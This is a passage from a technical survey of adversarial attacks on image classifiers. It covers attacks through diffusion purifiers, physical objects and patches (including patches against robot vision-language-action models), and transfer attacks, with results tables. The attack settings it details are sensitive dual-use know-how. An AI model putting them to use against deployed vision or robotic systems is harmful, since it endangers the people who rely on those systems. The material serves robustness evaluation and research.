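A shortened chain saves memory and time. Lee and Kim's "surrogate process" removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the attack differentiates through those steps. Under the same assumption about backward passes, a gradient through 20 steps takes about a seventh of the compute of a checkpointed gradient through 100. But the shortened chain's gradient is biased, because it is the gradient of a slightly different purifier.

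### Were 2,000 gradients too few?

Gao and colleagues suspected early on that the evaluation of DiffPure was too weak, but lacked the compute to prove it. Attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took them several hours on a GPU with 11 GB of memory, and attacking even a single ImageNet image required more memory than that. At three hours per batch, attacking the 512 images that Nie and colleagues used would take eight days.

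They based their complaint about too few steps and samples on the much larger numbers that earlier attacks had used against simpler defenses. But their own attacks without EOT had broken three of those defenses with at most 1,000 gradients per picture, half the 2,000 used here.

They also argued that DiffPure fits their theory of trained invariance. In their account, adding noise makes predictions vary and denoising makes them agree again, so a perfect denoiser should give no protection. But protection depends on whether the attacker's changes survive the denoising, and agreement alone doesn't show that they do. A purifier that always restored the original picture would give the same prediction on every draw and still be robust.

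Gao and colleagues also objected that Nie and colleagues had not looked for adversarial examples that the diffusion model would leave intact. Nie and colleagues' closest experiment was an attack that maximized the difference between the diffusion model's input and output. Accuracy was 85.0% under this attack, compared with 75.9% under the same kind of attack on the whole defense. But its objective did not include the classifier, so it is a poor substitute for the test Gao and colleagues wanted.

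### Better gradients, more steps, the same number of samples

Lee and Kim showed, without using more samples per step, that the original evaluation had been too weak. The table below gives DiffPure's adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under four attacks, with the same type of classifier. Each attack used 20 samples per step.

| Gradient through the purifier | AutoAttack, 100 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
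|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Shortened chain, 20 denoising steps | 63.6% | 46.8% |

The first figure comes from Nie and colleagues, who ran AutoAttack's standard and random modes and reported the lower of the two accuracies. The other three come from Lee and Kim.

Switching from the adjoint method to the shortened chain lowered accuracy by 27.5 points under PGD but by only 7 under AutoAttack. Replacing AutoAttack with PGD, the longer attack, lowered accuracy by 16.8 points with the shortened chain but didn't lower it with the adjoint method, whose gradients are poor. The total drop of 23.8 points therefore doesn't divide neatly into a part from gradients and a part from the attack.

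PGD-200 and AutoAttack also use different algorithms, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of more steps. AutoAttack's random mode runs two attacks, so at 100 steps each it can use as many gradients as PGD-200, but the second attack starts over. AutoAttack's stopping rule and automatic step sizes may also have weakened it, as they may have against random transformations. Running PGD for 100 steps on the same shortened chain would separate the effect of more steps from that of the algorithm.

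Lee and Kim also ran PGD-200 with EOT-20 using gradients taken through chains of different lengths. The second defense in this table removes noise deterministically in 10 steps, so it has much less randomness than DiffPure.

| Defense | Gradient | Denoising steps in the attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, 100 steps | Adjoint | 100 | 74.4% |
| | Shortened chain | 20 | 46.8% |
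| | Shortened chain | 10 | 50.1% |
| | Shortened chain | 4 | 62.9% |
| Deterministic denoising, 10 steps | Adjoint | 10 | 70.5% |
| | Exact | 10 | 36.0% |
| | Shortened chain | 4 | 36.4% |

The comparison is cleanest for the deterministic defense, where exact gradients lowered accuracy by 34.5 points. The numbers of attack steps, samples and denoising steps were unchanged, so the whole drop came from the gradient. Four denoising steps were almost as good as the exact chain.

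Shortening the chain for DiffPure avoids the errors of the adjoint method, but it also adds fresh noise fewer times, which Lee and Kim point out may make the gradients less random. Their comparison can't separate these two effects, but an attack with checkpointed gradients through all 100 steps, at the same k and m, would help to do so.

In separate tests with more noise in the defense, adding denoising steps to the attack sometimes made it weaker. A longer chain of steps follows the real purifier more closely, but its gradients may also vary more, so 20 draws might no longer be enough.

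Randomness also seems to offer less protection when the attack uses better gradients. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy and a version with deterministic denoising only 39.9%, and they credited the difference to the extra randomness. In Lee and Kim's tests with better gradients, the figures were 46.8% and 36.0%, so the gap shrank from about 31 points to 11. The comparison is approximate because the deterministic versions used different solver steps, but much of the apparent benefit of randomness probably came from poor gradients.

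### Why testing more samples missed the problem

Nie and colleagues had checked whether 20 draws were enough, and their results suggested that they were. Under the ℓ∞ budget, accuracy stopped falling at 5 draws. Under an ℓ2 budget, the number of draws hardly mattered. An attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values needed about 20.

The test measures only whether variance still limits the attack. Extra draws don't reduce bias, so accuracy levels off once the variance is small, however large the bias is. One would expect a plateau at 5 draws from a badly biased gradient as well as from a good one. To detect the bias, an evaluator has to change how the gradient is computed while keeping the number of draws fixed.

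BPDA with the identity function has a more extreme form of the same problem, because it replaces every J_t with the identity. Lee and Kim compared BPDA with PGD that differentiates through the purifier or a shortened version of it. The table gives adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 20 draws per step for both attacks.

| Defense | BPDA, 100 steps | PGD through the purifier, 200 steps |
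|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP without guidance | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| GDMP, guided by squared error | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| GDMP, guided by structural similarity | 74.0% | 6.9% |

GDMP repeats the diffusion process four times and can use guidance, which pulls the image towards the input to preserve its content. This probably also preserves the attacker's changes. The three versions of GDMP look equally robust under BPDA, but their accuracy under the stronger attack ranges from 6.9% to 38.4%.

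PGD had twice as many steps in this comparison, so the drops don't come purely from the gradients. But more steps alone are unlikely to explain why the drop for GDMP ranged from 37 to 67 points depending on the guidance, since the number of steps doubled in every row.

Of these defenses, ADP is the most similar to the one in *Stochastic Security*, since it also moves the image repeatedly along a learned model's gradient. ADP takes at most eight such steps, so Lee and Kim could differentiate through it exactly, and their attack halved its accuracy. The 54.9% accuracy that *Stochastic Security* reports under BPDA is therefore probably too high, even though its attack had nearly stopped improving with more draws.

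### How far accuracy has fallen

Kang and colleagues changed the objective as well as the gradient. DiffAttack adds a loss that measures the distance between the image during denoising and the image at the same noise level while noise was being added. The attack maximizes the average of this distance over many noise levels. This gives it a useful signal in the middle of the chain, where the gradient of the classifier's loss may have vanished or exploded. Spreading the extra loss over the chain worked better than applying it only near the beginning or end.

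DiffAttack lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. These gains come from both the new loss and exact gradients, so they don't measure the effect of checkpointing alone.

*ADBM* (2024) re-evaluated DiffPure with a larger classifier, for which Nie and colleagues had reported 71.3% accuracy and Lee and Kim 51.1%. Its attack, which builds on several earlier ones, reduced accuracy to 45.8%. The 5.3-point difference from Lee and Kim's result could come from samples, steps or gradients, and we can't tell which from the totals.

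That 45.8% is the lowest of these results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. By 2025, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* was citing the original 70.6% as an overestimate. The correction also reversed the comparison with adversarial training. Nie and colleagues had reported DiffPure 5.4 points ahead of the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra data. In Lee and Kim's tests, a network of that kind kept 63.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with DiffPure's 46.8%. Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under PGD from 69.0% to 58.2% or less.

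Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger purifier, which kept 55.8% accuracy under attack with the smaller classifier. It purifies each picture eight times, for a total of 470 denoising steps, and takes a vote over ten such runs. They attacked it using gradients from six shortened chains, and the most effective chain had only 7 denoising steps. The longest had 20 and left accuracy at 56.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. All six were far shorter than the full chain, so exact gradients might lower the defense's accuracy further.

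The evidence on ImageNet is weaker still. Lee and Kim measured 38.7% accuracy for DiffPure at ε = 4/255, only about 2 points below the original result. However, they lacked the computing power for the full attack, so they cut it to 20 steps with 20 draws each and differentiated through at most 10 denoising steps. That is about a twentieth of the work per image that they did for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. The small drop may therefore be due more to the weaker attack than to a strong defense.

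Researchers are still proposing diffusion purifiers, including *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. Fully evaluating a diffusion purifier is slow even with a shortened chain. One experiment by Lee and Kim, with 200 attack steps, 20 draws per step and 30 network calls per draw, took almost ten days on one high-end GPU.

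## Physical objects and patches

An attacker who prints an object or a sticker can't adjust the pattern once it is in place. The pattern has to work from any side, near or far, in sun or shade, even if the printer gets some colors wrong. The attacker's goal is therefore to succeed on average across these conditions, so averaging does more than reduce gradient noise.

An attack on one fixed photograph has an exact gradient because nothing in it is random, but this is the gradient of the loss on that photograph, not of the expected loss over transformations. Taking more steps may even make the adversarial changes less likely to survive printing and photographing. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that printed and photographed pictures from the one-step fast gradient sign method stayed adversarial more often than those from iterative attacks. The paper suggests that iterative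 attacks rely on subtler changes, which photographing is more likely to destroy. The one-step changes may also have been larger, since that method moves each pixel value the full distance ε.

"Without EOT" therefore means something different here than it did for randomized defenses. Those defenses applied a new transformation at every step, even when the attack computed only one gradient per step. An ordinary classifier applies none, so an attacker who leaves out the transformations optimizes against the same view every time. An attacker who draws one new view per step optimizes the same average as EOT-40, but with noisier gradients.

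Fooling many views also takes a larger perturbation. Suppose the classifier's margin in each of n views is linear in the surface pattern, and the n gradients have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, an attack on one view lowers that view's margin by ε and leaves the others unchanged. Moving along the average gradient lowers every margin by ε/√n, so fooling four views as firmly as one takes twice the budget. Real views overlap, which helps the attacker. If any two gradients have a cosine of ρ, the reduction is

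$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

which never falls below ε√ρ. With ρ = 0.25, doubling the budget is enough for any number of views. More draws per step would find the average direction more accurately, but they wouldn't lower this price.

### From a tabby cat to a printed turtle

In the original EOT experiments, Athalye and colleagues tested the method against single-view attacks. They tried to make a classifier label a picture of a tabby cat "oil filter" at every zoom level from 1x to 5x, with ε = 0.05 (about 13/255). PGD on the unzoomed picture worked only at 1x. An attack on five fixed zoom levels (1x, 2x, 3x, 4x and 5x) worked at those levels but not between them. Only EOT, which drew zoom levels at random from the whole range, worked throughout.

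Athalye, the paper's first author, reported a similar result for rotation in his tutorial *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*. He first perturbed a picture of a cat so that the classifier labeled it guacamole, using 100 steps on one view. The attack failed when he rotated the picture by 22.5 degrees. A second version, with 10 random rotations per step for 300 steps, worked over the full range from −45 to 45 degrees. It used 30 times as many gradients and four times the perturbation budget (8/255 instead of 2/255), so the comparison shows the effect of covering a range of rotations but not how much extra computation or perturbation that requires.

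For the main experiments, Athalye and colleagues drew each setting uniformly from the ranges below. Color values run from 0 to 1.

| Transformation | 2D pictures | Simulated 3D objects | Printed 3D objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.9 to 1.4 | – | – |
| Camera distance | – | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | ±22.5° | any | any |
| Translation | anywhere in the frame | ±0.05 | ±0.05 |
| Background color | – | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
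| Brightness, added | ±0.05 | – | ±0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplied | – | – | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each color channel, added | – | – | ±0.15 |
| Each color channel, multiplied | – | – | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.1 | – | 0 to 0.1 |

The ranges for printed objects include large color errors because the 3D printer reproduced colors poorly. Athalye and colleagues expected that a more accurate printer or a more detailed model of the printing errors would have allowed smaller perturbations.

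All the attacks were targeted. On average, the classifier assigned the attacker's class to 96.4% of the random transformations of a 2D picture (1,000 pictures) and 83.4% of the views of a simulated object (200 objects). The researchers then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. It also misclassified most of the other photographs, often as something close to the target, such as "revolver" or "coffee".

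The photographs don't follow the distribution in the table, since a person chose the viewpoints, and two objects are too few to measure how much printing reduces attack success. They do show that a rough simulation can be good enough for an attack to work on a printed object. EOT doesn't guarantee success outside the simulated range of transformations, and a range can also be too wide for any attack to succeed. Athalye and colleagues give the example of a transformation that replaces every pixel value with a random one.

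Each step for the 3D objects averaged over 40 poses, at least 8 of them new. Reusing the others probably saved rendering work. If exactly 8 poses are new each time and every pose stays for five steps, a single step has the noise of EOT-40. But if the gradient at each pose also changes slowly, the total movement over many steps is about as noisy as under EOT-8, because each step adds only 8 new poses.

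### Patches and one new draw at a time

An adversarial patch is a small printed pattern that the attacker places in a scene, with no limit on how much the pixels under it change. Many patches have to work on any picture, so their objective is an average over pictures as well as transformations. Let A be the gradient's variance between pictures, and W its average variance between transformations of the same picture. If each step uses B pictures with q independent draws for each, the variance of the average gradient is

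$$\frac{A}{B} + \frac{W}{Bq}$$

The step computes m = Bq gradients. With m fixed, the second term is constant and the first is smallest at q = 1, so using more pictures with one draw each is better than transforming the same picture repeatedly. This supports the common practice of transforming the patch once per picture and averaging over the batch and later steps.

*Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) studies a different kind of attack, in which the attacker tampers with training pictures so that the finished network reacts to a trigger. Training on every transformed variant would take too much computing, so the method draws one random transformation for each tampered picture each time it is used. The same approach works for patches when the picture set is large. *Vision Transformers* (2025) optimized patches on 5,000 pictures, with random rotation of up to 20 degrees, sizes from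 25% to 125% of the original, and random changes in shear, brightness, contrast and noise. One pass over that set with one draw per picture would average over 5,000 transformations.

Other patch attacks also average over several transformations within each step. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give unusually complete settings for patches against models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. They computed the patches on the public vision-language models that the robot models descend from. The patch covers 5% of the image at a random location. Training has 3,500 outer steps, each making four Adam updates on four frames. Every update averages gradients over 8 draws of shear, rotation, brightness, contrast and noise.

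That comes to 14,000 updates and 112,000 draws, or 448,000 gradients if each draw covers all four frames. If A and W were equal, using 32 frames with one independent draw each would reduce the variance per update by a factor of 4.5 compared with four frames with 8 draws each, for the same number of gradients. The difference would be smaller if the frames look much alike, as frames from one robot task may. Pang and colleagues run this optimization once per patch, whereas an evaluator of a randomized defense has to run one for every test picture.

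In a control test on one robot model, a plain grey patch the same size as the optimized one cut average task success from 68.75% to 48.15%. Any figure for an optimized patch includes this effect of blocking the view, which doesn't depend on gradients.

### Does an attack have to cover every view?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient framework for generating robust adversarial examples*, argue that standard EOT wastes draws. They treat the transformations as n sampling points and model the sampling as a coupon-collector problem, which concerns the number of random draws needed to see each of n equally likely items at least once. They propose an adaptive sampler and prove that it reduces the complexity from O(n log n) to O(n).

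Take the five zoom levels of the tabby cat. The first draw always gives a new level. The next draw gives a new one with probability 4/5, so the second level takes 5/4 draws on average, and the remaining three take 5/3, 5/2 and 5. The total is

$$5\left(\frac{1}{5}+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{2}+1\right) \approx 11.4$$

A sampler that never repeats a level needs 5 draws, which is 56% fewer. For 100 levels, the totals are about 519 and 100.

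The saving that Zhang and colleagues measured is much smaller, up to 23% on average. Even with two points, avoiding repeats would reduce the expected number of draws from 3 to 2, a saving of 33%. Either the adaptive sampler needs well over n draws, or covering the points is only part of the work an attack requires. A 23% saving would still matter to an attacker who pays for each query, which is the use Zhang and colleagues emphasize.

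The cat experiment suggests that coverage is the wrong goal. The attack on five fixed zoom levels covered every level at every step and still failed between them. Adding levels would shrink the gaps, but the coupon-collector count depends on how finely the attacker divides the range. Dividing the range from 1x to 5x into steps of 0.01 gives 401 levels and raises the expected number of draws from 11 to about 2,600, although the attacker's task is the same. The important factor is how quickly the gradient changes from one view to the next. If neighboring views have similar gradients, a draw at one also helps at the others, so the attack can work at views it never sampled, which always exist when the ranges are continuous, as in the table above.

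Visiting a view once isn't enough either, because later steps change the pattern and may undo the success there.

Avoiding repeats does have a benefit, but it comes from lower variance. If N of n equally likely points enter the average without repeats, the variance is

$$\frac{V}{N}\cdot\frac{n-N}{n-1}$$

instead of V/N. With five points and five draws, the average is exact. With 1,000 points and 10 draws, the variance falls by less than 1%. An attacker with a handful of possible transformations should go through all of them, while for large or continuous sets the method hardly matters.

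Even coverage may also be the wrong aim if some views are much harder than others. *Controllable Evaluation and Generation of Physical Adversarial Patch on Face Recognition* (2022) draws difficult conditions more often, with probability proportional to e^J, where J is the loss the attacker wants to lower. If three conditions have losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 3, the last gets about 90% of the draws. Averaging the resulting gradients without correcting for the unequal odds changes the objective, because

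$$\sum_i P_i \nabla J_i = \nabla \log \sum_i e^{J_i}, \qquad P_i = \frac{e^{J_i}}{\sum_j e^{J_j}}$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smooth approximation to the largest loss, so the attack concentrates on the worst conditions instead of the average one. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) searches for the worst transformations with Bayesian optimization, which uses past results to choose the next trial, followed by gradient steps on the transformation. This search requires additional gradient computations. It suits an attacker whose object must work from every side, but an attacker who needs only one success among many camera frames would do better with the plain average.

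### More views and wider ranges

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, tested patches made with different amounts of EOT. They reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a fixed patch to an object and rendered it from many viewpoints. All the patches in this comparison were for targeted attacks on classifiers. Each run had up to 5,000 steps, so the maximum number of gradients grew with the number of views per step.

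| EOT setting | Views per step | Rotation | Translation | Scale | Success away from the original view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, always the same | none | none | none | almost none |
| Weak | 4 | ±5° | 3 pixels | 0.95 to 1.05 | slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | ±20° | 12 pixels | 0.7 to 1.25 | much better |
| Very strong | 16 | ±30° | 18 pixels | 0.6 to 1.4 | no consistent further gain |

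Because the ranges widen along with the sample count, the levelling off of success at 8 samples doesn't show the effect of sample count alone. The improvement from weak to strong could come entirely from the wider ranges. Using 16 samples might have helped if the range had stayed the same, or 8 might already have been more than enough.

Another of their tests suggests that the transformation ranges mattered. Patches trained only with geometric changes, such as rotation, scaling and perspective, did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches trained with all the transformations. Patches trained only with blur, noise and compression, or only with reduced camera resolution, had close to zero success at most distances and angles. If these variants all used the default of 8 views per step, the kind of transformation explains the difference, rather than the number of views. Isolating the effect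 of the number of views would require keeping the strong ranges and comparing 8 views per step with one new view per step and eight times as many steps.

Yuan and Zhang also printed patches and photographed them in seven scenes, so the transformations can be checked against real photographs. The printed patches succeeded in 45.3% of photographs, and their 3D renderings predicted 46.0%. These figures are close partly because errors cancelled out, since the renderings predicted too much success beyond 3 meters. Many EOT attacks instead paste a flat, geometrically warped patch into the picture, and this method predicted 51.7%. At distances under a meter and angles of 45 degrees or more, it predicted 59.9%, but the printed patches succeeded only 0.2% of the time.

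An attacker who trains on such flat views averages over pictures that no camera will take, and drawing more of them won't correct the error. Nor will drawing more views make up for anything else the training views leave out. When Yuan and Zhang moved patches to the same kind of object in other scenes, the success rate fell almost to the rate without a patch.

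## Transfer to other models: averaged copies against single gradients

In a transfer attack, the attacker can compute gradients for the surrogate but not for the target. Most surrogates are ordinary classifiers with exact gradients, so there is no sampling noise to average away. Attackers who average gradients over altered copies of the image are instead trying to correct for the difference between the surrogate and the target.

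### An exact gradient of the wrong model

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many transfer attacks under the same settings. They used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the surrogate and attacked 1,000 pictures with ε = 16/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full step, fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the pictures. I-FGSM, which is PGD with no random start and ten steps of size ε/10, each using an exact gradient, fooled it on 99.6%. But on seven other networks without defenses, I-FGSM succeeded on an average of 19.6% of pictures, compared with 28.5% for FGSM.

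A simple model explains how altered copies can help. Write the surrogate's gradient for copy j of the picture as

$$G_j = s + b + w_j$$

where s is the part that the target shares, b is peculiar to the surrogate and the same for every copy, and w_j is peculiar to the surrogate but changes from copy to copy. Suppose these parts are perpendicular, the w_j are independent and average to zero, and W is their expected squared length. The cosine between s and the average of m copies is then roughly

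$$\frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert s\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2 + W/m}}$$

With illustrative values of ‖s‖² = 1, ‖b‖² = 4 and W = 12, the cosine is 0.24 for one copy, 0.35 for 4 and 0.42 for 16, and it never exceeds 0.45 however many copies are averaged.

W/m shrinks in the same way as sampling noise, but w_j behaves like noise only if the attacker changes the copies at random. If every step uses the unaltered picture, w hardly changes from step to step, so a hundred steps average it out no better than one. Changing the picture can't remove b, and to reduce it the attacker needs a different surrogate or several surrogates.

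In *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021) offer another interpretation, treating the transformation as part of the model. Averaging over rotations then attacks a family of models related to the surrogate, in the hope that the target resembles some of them.

### Momentum and random resizing, with one gradient per step

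MI-FGSM adds momentum to I-FGSM. Like the momentum attacks on randomized defenses, it keeps a velocity, but it divides each new gradient by the sum of its absolute entries and moves the image by the sign of the velocity. The division stops a few large gradients from dominating. Xiang and colleagues set the momentum constant μ to 1, so all the gradients so far count equally. On a deterministic surrogate, these gradients differ only because each step starts from a slightly different image.

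The diverse inputs method (DIM) adds random variation without computing extra gradients. At each step, it randomly resizes the picture, pads it to a fixed size and computes one gradient. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, DIM resized and padded the picture with probability 0.7 and otherwise left it unchanged. With momentum, a ten-step attack therefore averages gradients from about seven random resizings and about three from the picture without resizing.

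In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) tested random resizing with and without momentum. They generated adversarial pictures on ResNet-34, with ε = 8/255 and ten steps, and tested them on Inception-v3. I-FGSM alone succeeded on 20.6% of pictures. Adding random resizing raised this to 35.6%, adding momentum raised it to 36.8%, and adding both raised it to 54.9%. All four attacks used ten gradients per picture.

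### Averaging over several copies

Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) looks at pictures close to the current one. It defines the vector

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\nabla L(f(x'), y)\right] - \nabla L(f(x), y)$$

where x′ is a random picture near x, and adds V(x) to the gradient before updating the velocity. Despite the attack's name, V is not a variance but the difference between an average gradient and the gradient at x. As Wang and colleagues write the update, the two gradients at x cancel and only the average over nearby pictures remains. VMI-FGSM is then EOT with added noise as the transformation, plus momentum. If an implementation reuses V from the previous step instead, the update has the same form as a control variate.

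Averaging over nearby images favors perturbations that keep the loss high across a region. This should help if the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. If L_target(x) = L(x + d) for an unknown shift d, the attacker's expected loss on the target is the surrogate's loss averaged over d. Finding a sharp peak in the surrogate's loss then helps little, because even a small shift moves the target's peak away from that point.

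Other attacks alter the picture more visibly:

- The scale-invariant method (SIM) averages gradients over copies scaled by different factors.
- Admix blends a small portion of a picture from another class into each copy.
- The structure-invariant attack (SIA) cuts the picture into blocks and applies a different transformation to each.
- Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) rearranges the blocks and rotates them.

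If SIM uses a fixed list of factors, its average has no sampling noise, so more copies help only by adding new factors. BSR has far more possible variants, since four blocks can be arranged in 24 ways even before any rotation. However, an alteration helps only while the surrogate still recognizes the picture. The gradient of a copy too scrambled to classify could lose the shared part s along with the peculiar parts.

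### Success rates at ten steps

The table shows average success rates from the benchmark, in percent, excluding the surrogate. The undefended targets are three convolutional networks and four transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches. The defended targets include an adversarially trained network, randomized smoothing and DiffPure. Every attack except FGSM took ten steps, and MI-FGSM and all the attacks listed below it used momentum.

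| Attack | Gradients per step | Seven undefended targets | Five defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 1 | 28.5 | 28.9 |
| I-FGSM | 1 | 19.6 | 24.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| DIM | 1 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| MaskBlock | several | 39.9 | 32.8 |
| SIM | several | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | several | 54.6 | 40.8 |
| Admix | several | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| DEM | several | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| SIA | several | 81.0 | 51.7 |
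| BSR | several | 84.5 | 54.3 |

The best attacks in the table average over several copies, but averaging alone doesn't explain their success. MaskBlock, which covers one block of the picture at a time and adds up the gradients, did worse than DIM, which uses a single gradient, and so did SIM. Among the attacks with several gradients per step, success on undefended targets ranges from 39.9% to 84.5%, so the choice of alteration matters a great deal.

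Comparing DIM with DEM comes closest to a direct test of averaging. Both resize the picture, but DEM averages over several copies at each step. DEM raised success on undefended targets by 25.5 points, but it also uses different resizing factors, so a wider range of sizes may account for part of the gain.

All these attacks except FGSM have the same number of steps, so those that average over copies use several times as many gradients as DIM. Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report the number of gradients, but their own tables omit it and leave each attack's settings to the released code. The 25.5-point gap therefore doesn't show whether DIM would have caught up with DEM if it had used as many gradients. Comparing FGSM with I-FGSM shows that extra steps don't always help, but neither attack transforms the image, so neither can average out w over successive steps.

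The benchmark's success rates also count every misclassified picture, including any that the target gets wrong without an attack. This matters most for the adversarially trained network, where I-FGSM scored 39.7% and BSR only 44.8%. Ordinary errors probably make up much of both figures. The small differences on defended targets may therefore understate how much the stronger attacks improve on the weaker ones.

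### When methods overlap

Tao and colleagues combined four input transformations with different optimizers. The table averages their success rates over the same seven target models (three convolutional networks and four transformers). NCS is a newer momentum attack that took about 14 times as long as MI-FGSM to run the same ten steps. TI smooths the gradient instead of altering the image.

| Transformation | No momentum | MI-FGSM | NCS |
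|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29.2 | 52.3 |
| Random resizing | 25.3 | 41.9 | 51.8 |
| Scaled copies (SIM) | 21.9 | 37.4 | 52.3 |
| Admix | 28.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| Gradient smoothing (TI) | 19.0 | 27.3 | 37.3 |

Without momentum, replacing random resizing with Admix, which averages gradients over several copies, raises success by 3.5 points. Adding momentum to random resizing instead raises it by 16.6 points and needs no extra gradients. An attacker who takes one random gradient per step should therefore add momentum before averaging over more copies.

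Random resizing with momentum (DIM) also beat VMI-FGSM, which reached 39.1% on these targets. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, however, VMI-FGSM beat DIM by 3.7 points. The two studies use different surrogates, budgets and targets, so neither attack is clearly stronger, but DIM needs less compute.

The gains aren't additive. Random resizing improved MI-FGSM by 12.7 points but didn't improve NCS, and neither did scaled copies. Once an attack has averaged out most of the variation between copies, adding another kind of copy removes little more. In the simple model, the attack is then close to the limit that b sets.

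Tao and colleagues' method, AdaMI, makes better use of each gradient by dividing each entry of the velocity by a running average of that entry's past size, instead of taking its sign. A pixel value whose velocity was recently large but is now small moves less than it would under a sign step. AdaMI raised average success from MI-FGSM's 29.2% to 31.3% but took 14% longer. The same change to NCS raised its average success from 52.3% to 54.3%. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges when the loss is concave, but a neural network's loss may not be concave, even within a small perturbation budget.

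### Do averaged gradients only make larger changes?

Some of the benefit may come from using more of the perturbation budget. With ten steps of ε/10, a pixel value reaches the limit only if all ten steps have the same sign. If the signs were random, the value would end up only about 25% of the way to the limit on average. This may be one reason FGSM, which takes a single full step, transfers better than I-FGSM. Momentum and averaging make the signs more consistent, so pixel values move further.

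The image measurements by Tao and colleagues are consistent with this. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of pictures by the features a neural network finds in them. A lower FID means the altered pictures are closer to the originals. The FID was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 40.5 for VMI-FGSM and 60.7 for NCS, and success rates on other networks rose in the same order. All four attacks had the same limit ε, so attacks compared at equal ε may not be equally visible.

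But larger changes can't fully explain why some attacks transfer better. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports a measure of average pixel error for several attacks on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255. Converted to brightness levels, the typical change was about 13 for GI-FGSM, a momentum attack that begins with several large steps, and 11 for ANDA, which averages gradients to estimate a distribution of perturbations. ANDA took three times as long, but its smaller changes were in better directions and succeeded on 70.9% of pictures across eight other networks, compared with 46.2% for GI-FGSM.

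### One convolution instead of many shifts

The translation-invariant method (TI) replaces sampled shifts with a cheap operation on a single gradient. For a shift t, the gradient of L(t(x)) with respect to the original picture is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same distance. Averaging it over shifts normally takes one backward pass per shift. TI assumes that the gradient at the shifted picture is close to the gradient at the original, so that

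$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[t^{-1}\left(\nabla L(t(x))\right)\right] \approx \mathbb{E}_t\left[t^{-1}\left(\nabla L(x)\right)\right] = K * \nabla L(x)$$

Here t⁻¹ shifts a gradient back, and K ∗ is a convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbors. The weights in K are the probabilities of the shifts. A 15 by 15 kernel covers 225 shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction, but the attacker still computes only one gradient.

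Xiang and colleagues extended this to rotation and scaling by converting the gradient to polar coordinates, which give each point's distance from the center and its angle around it. A rotation adds a constant to every angle, so it becomes a shift. Scaling multiplies every distance r by a factor s, which is roughly a shift only when s is close to 1. Scaling would be an exact shift if the distances were logarithmic, since log(sr) = log r + log s. Their affine-invariant (AI) attacks smooth the gradient once in ordinary coordinates and once in polar ones.

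They prove that the approximation error is at most c₁c₂, where c₁ limits how quickly the gradient changes with the picture and c₂ is the average distance between the original and transformed pictures. If both gradients have length at least c₃, their cosine is at least

$$1 - \frac{(c_1c_2)^2}{2c_3^2}$$

The bound is useful only if c₁c₂ is small. But shifting a detailed picture by one pixel can change many pixel values by more than ε, and attacks rely on changes of size ε having a large effect, so the bound may well be negative for real networks.

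Reading the convolution as a form of EOT has a deeper problem. If a classifier gave the same loss for every shifted copy, the average loss would equal the original loss, and the two gradients would also be equal. The correct EOT gradient would therefore not be smoothed, but TI would smooth it anyway. TI's success probably owes more to the smoothing itself, which removes fine detail that other networks may respond to differently.

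Smoothing helps mainly against defended targets. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, adding smoothing to MI-FGSM raised average success from 31.5% to 37.7% on defended targets but lowered it from 34.3% to 31.1% on undefended ones. Tao and colleagues saw a much larger drop in success with NCS on undefended targets, from 52.3% to 37.3%.

The next table shows average success rates, based on those Xiang and colleagues report, for attacks transferred from one surrogate, Inception-ResNet-v2, to six defenses. All nine attacks used ten steps with one gradient each, so their budgets were equal.

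| Attack | Plain gradient | Smoothed for shifts (TI) | Smoothed for shifts, rotation and scaling (AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.4% | 22.1% | 39.0% |
| With momentum | 42.2% | 47.1% | 53.0% |
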